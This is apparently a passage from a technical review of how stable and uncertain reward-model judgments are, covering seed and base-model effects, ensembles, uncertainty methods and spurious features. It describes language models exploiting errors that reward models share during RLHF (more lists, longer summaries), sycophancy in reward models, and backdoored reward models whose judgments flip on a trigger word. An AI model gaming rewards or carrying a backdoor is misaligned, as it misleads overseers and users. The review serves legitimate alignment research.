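When reward models chose between two answers, changing the fine-tuning seed flipped 10 to 14 percent of judgments, and changing the pretraining seed flipped 19 to 22 percent. With 16 answers, reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

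These rates are several times higher than the 1.1 to 5.0 percent that Shewale and colleagues found for rounding that lowered accuracy by less than a point. Part of the difference comes from the pairs, because two answers drawn from the same language model are often about equally good, whereas each RewardBench pair has a known better answer. We therefore can't use this comparison to measure how much more disruptive retraining is than rounding.

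When models were retrained, a new fine-tuning seed flipped more judgments at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million, and the effect of a new pretraining seed changed little with size. By contrast, rounding flipped far fewer judgments in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. The two studies used different model families, so size may not fully explain the difference. Still, a low flip rate under rounding is weak evidence that a retrained model would make the same judgments.

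Each reward model also overrated its own choices. When the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, they scored their choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored those choices 1.96 points above average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them 1.68 points above. A developer who checked a reward model only against others with the same pretraining seed would miss about half of the overrating that models with a different seed reveal.

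Disagreement between the reward models grew during RLHF. Every 2,000 training steps on the summary task, the team sampled five summaries of each post from the language model and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

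Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, since RLHF leads the language model towards answers unlike those in the preference data. A flip rate measured on answers from before RLHF may therefore understate how often judgments flip on the answers the reward model scores later.

### Errors that all the copies share

If the copies made unrelated errors, averaging their scores would cancel much of the error. The team tested this with ensembles of five reward models. At 3 billion parameters, the summary a single reward model picked from 64 beat one from the original language model 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble's pick won 87.3 percent of the time when its members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0 percent when they had different pretraining seeds. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller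 models' errors.

In RLHF, ensembles helped most when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, reducing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35 for single reward models. For ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

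But ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that their members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF with an ensemble of five reward models pretrained from different seeds, about half of the language model's answers contained lists. Training with each of three members alone had the same effect.

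On the summary task, RLHF with an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post also doubled. In training for factual consistency, every member of the ensemble led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

Reward models that disagree on a fifth of pairs can still push a language model in the same direction. The flip rate counts disagreements on individual pairs, where many features affect the margin and a different seed can reverse a close preference. The models can disagree on many such pairs while all slightly preferring longer answers, and RLHF amplifies that shared preference because it keeps rewarding length.

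Disagreement between these reward models would therefore have been a poor guide to the errors that mattered most in training. The team suggests that the models extrapolate the same way to answers far from the preference data. Counting features in that data would not have revealed the preference for lists either, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

### Ten scoring layers on one language model

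*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman. On four parts of RewardBench, the median variance of a score across the ten models was above 3.8.

The ten models were less independent than this suggests. The team first trained a single reward model from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. They then added nine more final layers, or *heads*, and trained only the ten heads for another half pass through about 50,000 preference pairs. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so all ten heads receive the same internal state as input. Comparing them tests much less than fine-tuning the whole network from a new seed would.

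The variance of raw scores also exaggerates the disagreement, because it includes differences that shift both scores in a pair together. Training does little to remove these differences because the loss depends only on the margin, so its gradient with respect to a head's weights is a multiple of the difference between the two internal states. If the internal states for a prompt's answers nearly always share some component, training hardly changes the heads' weights along it, and random differences between their starting weights remain.

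The revised version of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives the variance of both the scores and the margins.

| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the preferred answer's score | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

In every part, the margin varies less across heads than a single score does, and for reasoning its variance is hundreds of times lower. The heads gave almost identical margins on reasoning and differed most on chat, even though raw scores varied slightly more on reasoning than on chat.

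Margins can vary between heads without any judgment flipping, as when one head's margins are all 20 percent wider than another's. The 2025 paper treats variation in margins as proof that the heads disagree about preferences, but showing that would require comparing the variation with the size of each margin or counting the changes of sign.

The papers also give no accuracy for the ten heads, so we can't tell whether they were good reward models, or equally good. Banerjee and colleagues report that a separate ensemble of 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 58.6 percent accuracy on 485 held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Models this weak may disagree only because they failed to learn what the data contain.

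Both papers use the variance to make RLHF more cautious. In the 2025 version, the penalty for moving away from the original language model is multiplied by the variance of the answer's score. The team trained 80 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with this method and 80 in the ordinary way, using the ten heads as the reward. When a larger reward model scored the results, 29 percent of the ordinary copies did worse than the original model, compared with 5 percent of the cautious ones.

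It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from knowing which scores were uncertain. The method uses the variance of raw scores, which includes differences that don't affect any judgment. In the algorithm as presented, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1, whereas the variance averaged more than 4 on RewardBench, so part of the improvement could come from a stronger penalty on every answer.

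The theory behind the method assumes that reward models' scores scatter around the true reward. Errors the models share, such as a preference for long answers, violate this assumption, and the scores can vary little where these errors are large.

Estimating a variance also takes more than a few copies of the reward model. In the earlier paper's simulations, where the true rewards were known, ignoring uncertainty gave a worse result than the starting point 3.4 percent of the time. Using variances estimated from five reward models lowered this to 2.3 percent, but estimating them from only three raised it to 5.2 percent.

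### Love and freedom

Changing the seed alters a reward model at random, while changing the base model may shift many of its value judgments in the same direction. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such differences in ten public reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Models from Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000 tokens and those from Google's Gemma 2 family about 256,000. Because they scored every token, the researchers didn't have to guess which answers might be revealing.

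A reward model with a Gemma base ranked "love" highest, while one from the same developer with a Llama base ranked "freedom" highest.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the base model was responsible. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on RewardBench. The six Llama-based models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and ranked between tenth and twentieth. When the researchers analysed how similarly pairs of models ordered the tokens, closeness in RewardBench rank explained most of the pattern. The base model's remaining effect was weak and not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

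Both reward models, despite their different base models, gave very low scores to some words for minority groups as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The researchers suggest that such words appear unusually often in the rejected answers of preference datasets. If so, the bias comes from data shared by reward models with different base models, and comparing base models would not expose it.

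In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used two categories of words from psychology. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals and achievement. *Communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The team tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

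On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

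The Llama-based models' preference for agency is relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, the order reversed for care, as expected, but not for authority, loyalty or sanctity, so the evidence for a general difference in those three values is weaker.

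### Where the preferences come from

The team found the same difference between agency and communion in the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning.

They also compared the two language models as if one were a version of the other trained with a reward. Suppose RLHF turns a language model that gives an answer probability p into one that gives it probability q. In the standard theory, q is proportional to p × e^(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly the reward affects the result. Solving for r gives

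r = (log q − log p) / β + c,

where c is the same for all answers to a prompt. The formula produces extreme values for tokens that neither model would ever choose, so the researchers weighted the difference by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

When p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, a high score means that Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size, so a larger base model would probably not remove it.

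### Retraining with the same preference data

Public reward models differ in more than their base model. To control for this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and training settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and used each copy to score the vocabulary.

One pair of models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model's scores for agency words had risen, and so had the Llama-based model's scores for communion words, so the preference data were making the two models more alike.

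The team then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more comparisons reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

That number does not apply to every base model. Reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B preferred communion words even more strongly than Gemma-based models did. Even with the most data, they still had gaps with both the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. During the Skywork training, Qwen's gap did not narrow at all.

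A public pair of reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a training method that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved the language model's preferences. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The number of comparisons is probably a crude measure of the data needed to reduce the gap. General preference data cover coding, homework and chat, and few of the comparisons may involve a choice between freedom and close relationships. A smaller set focused on that choice might reduce the gap faster, though the experiment did not try one.

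The controlled experiment is strong evidence that the base model matters. But Llama and Gemma differ in size, vocabulary and earlier training, and the experiment does not isolate which of these produced the gap. The team also did not measure how much the gap varies between seeds, because they fixed the random seeds to make the runs reproducible. One unusual seed is unlikely to explain the gap, since the results were similar across datasets.

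One-word answers are also unlike the answers reward models normally score. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues saw similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, which they found with an optimization method. Neither study measured how often judgments between two full-length answers flip when the base model changes, so there is no figure to compare with the 19 to 22 percent for T5 pretraining seeds.

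### Stability near one model and across base models

A judgment is *locally stable* if it survives small changes to one trained model's weights. It is *stable across base models* if reward models built from different base models agree on it. A judgment can be locally stable without being stable across base models.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents. Answer A recommends the job and answer B recommends staying. A reward model scores advice on how much it supports independence and how much it supports family ties. Answer A is one unit higher than answer B on independence and one unit lower on family ties.

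Suppose the Llama-based version gives independence a weight of 1.0 and family ties 0.6, and the Gemma-based version reverses these weights. The margin of A over B is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the first model and −0.4 in the second, so they reach opposite judgments. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each weight gives the margin a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. Reversing either judgment would take a shift of more than five standard deviations, which practically never happens. A tester who perturbed only one model would therefore call its judgment stable.

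Retraining with new fine-tuning seeds can also miss the disagreement. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is better than the other on both qualities by equal amounts. Both weights then get the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them. Every Llama-based copy keeps its difference of 0.4 and prefers A, and every Gemma-based copy prefers B. Copies with the same base model agree because of that shared starting point, even though the preference data don't determine whether A or B is better.

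Real reward models are not this simple, and the T5 experiments show that changing the fine-tuning seed does flip some judgments. But the example shows why training more copies from one base model may not help, because averaging over many fine-tuning seeds removes the random differences between copies and leaves whatever preference they all inherited.

Perturbing the weights in directions where the loss is flat could in principle reveal an inherited preference. In the example, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged, so a method such as local ensembles would show that the data do not determine the judgment. The Laplace approximation could also show this, though the flip probability would depend on its prior. Rounding is less likely to reveal the preference because its errors are usually small and do not follow the flat directions.

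It is not yet known whether these methods can predict disagreement between base models in practice. A direct check is to train a second reward model from another base model on the same preference data and compare their judgments. For models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, this takes fairly little compute if only low-rank adapters are trained, as Christian and colleagues did. If the two models disagree about the job abroad, the developer learns that the choice of base model determined the answer, but not which answer is better.

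## Are weight-fragile judgments more often wrong?

Judgments that flip are wrong more often than the rest. This follows from arithmetic when the two versions of the reward model are equally accurate overall. If they disagree about a pair with a known better answer, exactly one is right. Each must therefore be right on half of the disputed pairs, so a flipped judgment is wrong half the time, whatever the model's usual error rate.

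The rounding experiments fit this closely. When Shewale and colleagues rounded the Llama 1B reward model to NF4, about half of the judgments that flipped had been wrong before rounding, compared with 10 percent of those that stayed the same.

However, the flips exposed only 17 percent of the model's errors. If each version errs on a share e of pairs and the two disagree on a share d, the flips expose d / (2e) of the model's errors. For example, with an error rate of 20 percent and a flip rate of 5 percent, the flips would expose one error in eight. If a developer compares many copies, the disputed judgments may be wrong less than half the time, because a single dissenting copy is often the one that is wrong.

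Judgments that flip when the weights are perturbed have a high error rate, but judgments with margins near zero also tend to be wrong about half the time, and finding those takes only a single run of the original model. The error rate among flips therefore does not show that perturbing the weights is worthwhile. Some of the errors may also not be real mistakes, because if raters split evenly on a pair, any judgment will conflict with half of them.

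### Close calls and missing data

A judgment can be fragile because the case is close or because the training data contain too little information about it. In the example of the father's diagnosis, people may split evenly over whether the daughter should tell her sister. The correct margin is then near zero, and more labels would only confirm the split. Researchers call uncertainty of this kind *aleatoric*.

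Alternatively, nearly everyone might agree about the daughter, but the training data might include hardly any questions about family secrets. Equally good models could then reach opposite judgments. Only this kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, because more comparisons on such questions would show which judgment is correct.

The flip probability is Φ( −|m| / √(g′Σg) ), where m is the margin and √(g′Σg) is its standard deviation. A judgment can flip because it is a close call, which makes the margin small, or because data are missing, which makes the standard deviation large. A count of flips doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

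*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, sets out a standard way to separate them. Let p be the probability that one model gives to a rater preferring answer A, and let p̄ be the average of p over all the models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p).

The left side is the total uncertainty about a rater's label. Var(p), the variance between models, is the epistemic part, and the last term is the aleatoric part.

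Suppose half the models give A a 52 percent chance and half give it 48 percent. The total variance is 0.25, of which only 0.0004 is epistemic. If half instead give A a 95 percent chance and half give it 5 percent, the total is still 0.25, but 0.2025 of it is epistemic. The epistemic part, like Rashomon Capacity, distinguishes a real conflict between models from a near tie.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested measures of both on a facial-expression classifier, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At picking out faces on which people disagreed, the aleatoric measure scored 0.897 and the epistemic measure 0.861. At recognising corrupted images, the epistemic measure scored only 0.699 at the strongest level of corruption,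 slightly above the 0.663 for a single model's confidence. A high epistemic score may therefore still indicate a close call.

### Scoring an error detector

The scale in that study is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For fragility, AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one wrong and one right judgment in which the wrong one has the higher fragility score, with ties counting as half. It measures the quality of the whole ranking, so it does not depend on where a developer sets the threshold between fragile and stable.

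A developer who plans to set aside the fragile judgments also needs to know the error rate among those that remain. Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgments, 200 of them wrong. Setting aside 200 at random leaves an error rate of about 20 percent. If the 200 most fragile judgments include 90 of the errors, setting those aside instead lowers the rate to 13.8 percent.

Setting aside the judgments with the smallest margins may work almost as well, and it requires no perturbation. If the 200 judgments with the smallest margins include 85 errors, setting them aside lowers the error rate to 14.4 percent. Perturbing the weights would then have found only five more errors.

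It is essential to compare the fragility score with the margin alone because the score includes the margin and may add nothing to its ranking of judgments, as with the single-σ formula for rounding. A stricter test checks whether, among judgments with similar margins, the more fragile ones are wrong more often.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) shows how a simple baseline can match an uncertainty score. It studied ensembles that predict how a physical scene will change. Disagreement among the members and prediction error both grew with the number of steps predicted ahead, so across all predictions, that number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Disagreement had to be tested at a fixed number of steps to show what it added.

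### Gleave and Irving's ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether developers could use ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. This approach, called *active learning*, should save money if models learn more from some labels than from others. They fine-tuned reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. Each ensemble member had a different random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data.

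In the active learning test, a 417-million-parameter model could receive 4,096 labels. For each label, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most did not produce a significantly more accurate model than choosing at random. Choosing the one with the smallest margin, meaning the predicted probability closest to one half, didn't either. Gleave and Irving suggest that the comparisons with small margins were mostly close calls, where a rater's label is noisy and adds little information.

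To find out whether disagreement among ensemble members was itself a poor predictor of error, the researchers ran a second test in which they knew the correct probabilities. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate labels for new ensembles. They then measured each ensemble's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance among the members' predictions was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. A rank correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation in error rank.

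Disagreement therefore gave only a little information about error, and the test does not show how much of it a margin would also have provided. The test also measured error in the predicted probability, which can be large without changing the judgment. For example, a model that assigns 60 percent where the oracle assigns 90 still ranks the same answer higher.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that changing the pretraining seed produced much more disagreement than changing the fine-tuning seed, which supports part of this explanation. They did not test whether the extra disagreement fell on the pairs the models got wrong.

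Disagreement can still help identify errors when models share a starting point. The ensembles in *Nothing to Disagree About* all used the same fixed features, and for predictions one step ahead, their disagreement identified the worst quarter of errors with an AUROC of 0.80. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 at one step but only about 0.2 at 11 to 15 steps. If reward models behave similarly, disagreement between copies of one base model would identify errors best on familiar cases, although detecting errors matters more on unfamiliar ones.

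### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to attach an uncertainty to a reward model's scores:

- 20 small neural networks that all read the internal state of one fixed language model
- eight low-rank adapters, each trained separately
- 20 dropout patterns applied just before the final layer of a language model trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities imply a reward
- a Bayesian linear head, which is one final layer with a Laplace approximation over its weights.

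Each method gives each answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a fixed multiplier. A judgment is *confident* if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The *confident-true rate* is the share of all judgments that are confident and right, and the *confident-false rate* is the share that are confident and wrong.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 judgments are right and 200 are wrong, and that 500 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones are confident. As shares of all 1,000 judgments, the confident-true rate is 50 percent and the confident-false rate is 5 percent. Of the 550 confident judgments, 9 percent are wrong, compared with 33 percent of the other 450. The study combines the two rates into a ranking score that rises with confident right judgments and falls with confident wrong ones.

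The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the 20 small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

The starting model mattered more. The researchers began either from ordinary Qwen3 language models or from Skywork reward models, which Skywork built from Qwen3 and trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from Skywork raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. The gains were largest for the two methods that leave the language model fixed, because they can use only the features it already provides. With ordinary Qwen3 as the starting model, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout.

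The appendix plots the confident-true and confident-false rates without listing the numbers. According to its text, the confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. If total errors fall faster than confident errors, this kind of uncertainty score will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

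Calibration differed less between the methods. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was usually below 0.10. The actual frequencies usually fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.04 on average, although this figure rose sharply for the 20 small networks on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As with temperature scaling, this is weak evidence that a method can pick out fragile judgments.

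The overlap rule can also make stable judgments look uncertain, because it ignores the correlation between the two scores. In the earlier example, where each score has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the margin's standard deviation is about 0.45. If β is 2, the intervals stop overlapping only when the margin exceeds 4, which is about nine standard deviations.

*RewardUQ* did not include the margin alone as a baseline. A wide margin makes overlap less likely whatever the uncertainties are, so even a method with worthless uncertainties could achieve a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate. The study helps developers choose among the four methods, but it does not show whether any of them detects errors that the margin misses. It also reports no correlation between disagreement and error to compare with Gleave and Irving's 0.36.

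### Reward models on unfamiliar data

If fragility reflects missing data, it should be most useful on cases unlike the training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on only 6,766 preference pairs. The model reads both answers together and outputs the margin directly, so its uncertainty does not include the arbitrary constant in single-answer scores.

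Its final layer is linear in a list of features φ, and the team defined the uncertainty of a pair as

u = √(1 + k φ′Σφ),

where k is a constant and Σ is the inverse curvature of the training loss for that layer. Because the layer is linear, φ′Σφ is the earlier g′Σg restricted to the final layer, and u measures weight sensitivity separately from the margin.

Accuracy fell as u rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct content to attractive style. The team then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

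| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3 percent on RewardBench and 88.1 percent on RM-Bench. Sending it about a quarter of the pairs gained two thirds of the possible improvement on RewardBench and just over two fifths on RM-Bench.

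This is the most direct evidence that weight sensitivity helps find a reward model's errors on unfamiliar data. But random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and the main results do not include a baseline that sends the pairs with the smallest margins. Some of the gain may also come from recognising the subject. The reward model was right on only 54 percent of RM-Bench's coding pairs, compared with 91 percent of its safety pairs, so a score that only flagged code would have beaten random selection.

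The benefit was least clear on safety, the category closest to value judgments. When the team sent 42.5 percent of RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, safety accuracy was 90.0 percent if they sent the most uncertain pairs and 91.6 percent if they chose pairs at random. When they sent 44.1 percent of RM-Bench pairs, the figures were 92.7 percent and 91.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 was less than two points better than the reward model on safety in either benchmark, so there was little to gain from any choice of pairs.

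Ensembles did worse in another test on unfamiliar data. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models separately and found that the standard deviation of their scores was nearly the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. However, as with the ten scoring heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained, variation in raw scores could have hidden an increase in disagreement about margins.

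The same team reversed a share of the training labels to simulate noisy raters, and the ensemble's disagreement did not follow the amount of noise. This result counts only partly against the ensemble, because noisy labels mainly create aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty from the team's own method, which trains one model to output both a mean score and a variance, did follow the noise. It rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one.

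### Tests against the margin in other models

Two studies outside reward modelling compared uncertainty with a margin. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a language model to score answers and tested ways to choose which prompts to send to a better evaluator. Choosing prompts with small margins gained 5 percent of the best possible improvement. Asking the judge for a confidence interval with each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals gained 26 percent. Scoring the same answers several times and measuring the spread worked about as well. The study attributes the difference to margins mixing uncertainty with how hard the prompt is.

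*Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that simulate people's answers to surveys. Disagreement between models identified inaccurate estimates with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the size of the most common answer's lead. The spread of repeated samples from the same models did about as well, at 0.88.

The advantage over the margin is probably smaller for reward models than for survey simulations. In a survey, a narrow lead may mean that the population is divided, and a simulation can estimate a divided population accurately. A reward model has to choose one answer, so a margin near zero directly indicates that the choice could go either way.

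### Errors that do not look fragile

Some wrong judgments have wide margins, and a detector would have to find these to improve on the margin alone. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) asked whether confident errors are easier to disturb than confident correct answers, using yes-or-no factual questions and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Okutomi added small random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input text, and measured how far the final internal state moved.

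The internal state moved slightly more for confidently wrong answers than for confidently correct ones. The difference was 2.2 percent for Llama, 6.1 percent for a DeepSeek model and 0.4 percent for Qwen, and all three 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. The intervals for Llama and Qwen ruled out differences above 10 percent, but the DeepSeek interval reached 13.2 percent, so that result was inconclusive.

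Comparing only confident answers is a strength because it partly controls for the margin. But the result is only weak evidence about weight-fragility. Embeddings come from a table of weights, so adding noise to them resembles changing that table, except that a repeated word gets different noise each time. All the later layers stay fixed, and the noise doesn't depend on which directions the training data leave undetermined. The study also measured the total movement of the internal state, but only movement along the direction that the final layer uses to compute the score can change it.

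It is also unclear how the study grouped the answers. Okutomi collected the logs of answers and confidence ratings from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. If the groups came from those logs, the test compared questions that GPT-4.1 mini got right with questions it got wrong, and provides little evidence about whether the other three models' own errors were fragile.

Comparing a model with others can sometimes expose its confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a language model answered a question consistently across repeated attempts, other models disagreed with it more on average if the answer was wrong. This held for all five models tested, though the gap was smaller on questions where the model's own answers varied. Together with Okutomi's result, this suggests that an error can be stable near one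 model even though other models disagree with it, as with the inherited preferences of Llama and Gemma.

Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error that they all share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each model's score can be written as the answer's true quality plus that model's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount h and every model's error were lower by h, the shared error would be different, but all the scores, and therefore every measure of disagreement, would stay the same. The same argument applies to perturbed copies of a single reward model. Finding such an error requires information from outside the models, such as a human label or a program that can check the answer.

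## Do weight-fragile judgments rest on spurious features?

Copies of a reward model that all learned the same spurious feature may agree because of it. Flips between copies are therefore a good sign of spurious features only if equally good copies usually differ in how much they rely on such features.

Some methods assume a link of this kind. The reinforcement learning method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the error in the reward is no larger than some function of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by combining disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among human raters, so the assumption fails wherever the ensemble agrees on an error and the raters agree with each other. Checking the link requires a test for spurious features that does not depend on changing the weights.

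### Changing the answer or its representation

The simplest test for a length bias compares the average scores of long and short answers. It is unreliable because long answers may differ in other ways, such as thoroughness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each answer to change one attribute, then compares the scores.

Rewriting introduces a bias of its own because the rewriter also changes things it was told to leave alone. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model the researchers used, corrected typos almost every time. They therefore rewrite every answer twice. If y is a long answer, y′ a short rewrite of it and y″ a long rewrite of y′, the effect of length on the score is the average of

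r(x, y″) − r(x, y′)

over many answers. The rewriter has corrected the typos in both texts, so the correction cancels. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is accurate if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute.

To test the method, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6, its rewrite −5.6 and the rewrite of the rewrite also −5.6, so a single rewrite would have suggested that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. As they added more typos, the estimates from average scores and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

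On several leading reward models, double rewriting estimated much smaller effects of length than comparing average scores did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a result of poor measurement. A later study that also controlled for correctness did find that length affected scores, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them.

That study, *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a verbose correct one of about 480. An older model favoured the verbose answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, penalised them and more often preferred the wrong answer.

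Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the models' internal states. They subtracted the average internal state for concise answers from the average for verbose ones and scaled the difference to a vector p of length 1. They then replaced each internal state h with h − (p′h)p, which removes its component along p. This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The same technique reduced a bias against answers that began with an expression of doubt and a preference for certain positions in a list of answers.

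Removing a direction did not work for sycophancy. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had ranked correctly, the five models favoured the suggested answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. A spurious preference can therefore survive this test if the model does not represent it along a single direction.

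Comparing the five models' judgments would probably reveal the effect of length, because length raises scores in some models and lowers them in others. The comparison would be less useful for sycophancy, which affects all five in the same direction.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for spurious features without naming them in advance. The researchers changed answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and kept the changes that reversed a correct judgment. In one method, they found the words that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the judgment flipped. In another, they added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested models with a backdoor, which reverses judgments when a certain word appears in the prompt.

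They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an internal state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number is more likely to correspond to one concept. They call a number an unstable feature if the difference between its values for the two answers changes a lot, on average, when the text changes. Suppressing the numbers that rose most restored many correct judgments without retraining.

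A feature can be unstable in this sense without being spurious. A warning that an answer may be harmful is a claim about the answer, so a feature that responds to such warnings could be relevant in ordinary use. The study changes only the text, so it does not show whether the same features are also sensitive to weight changes.

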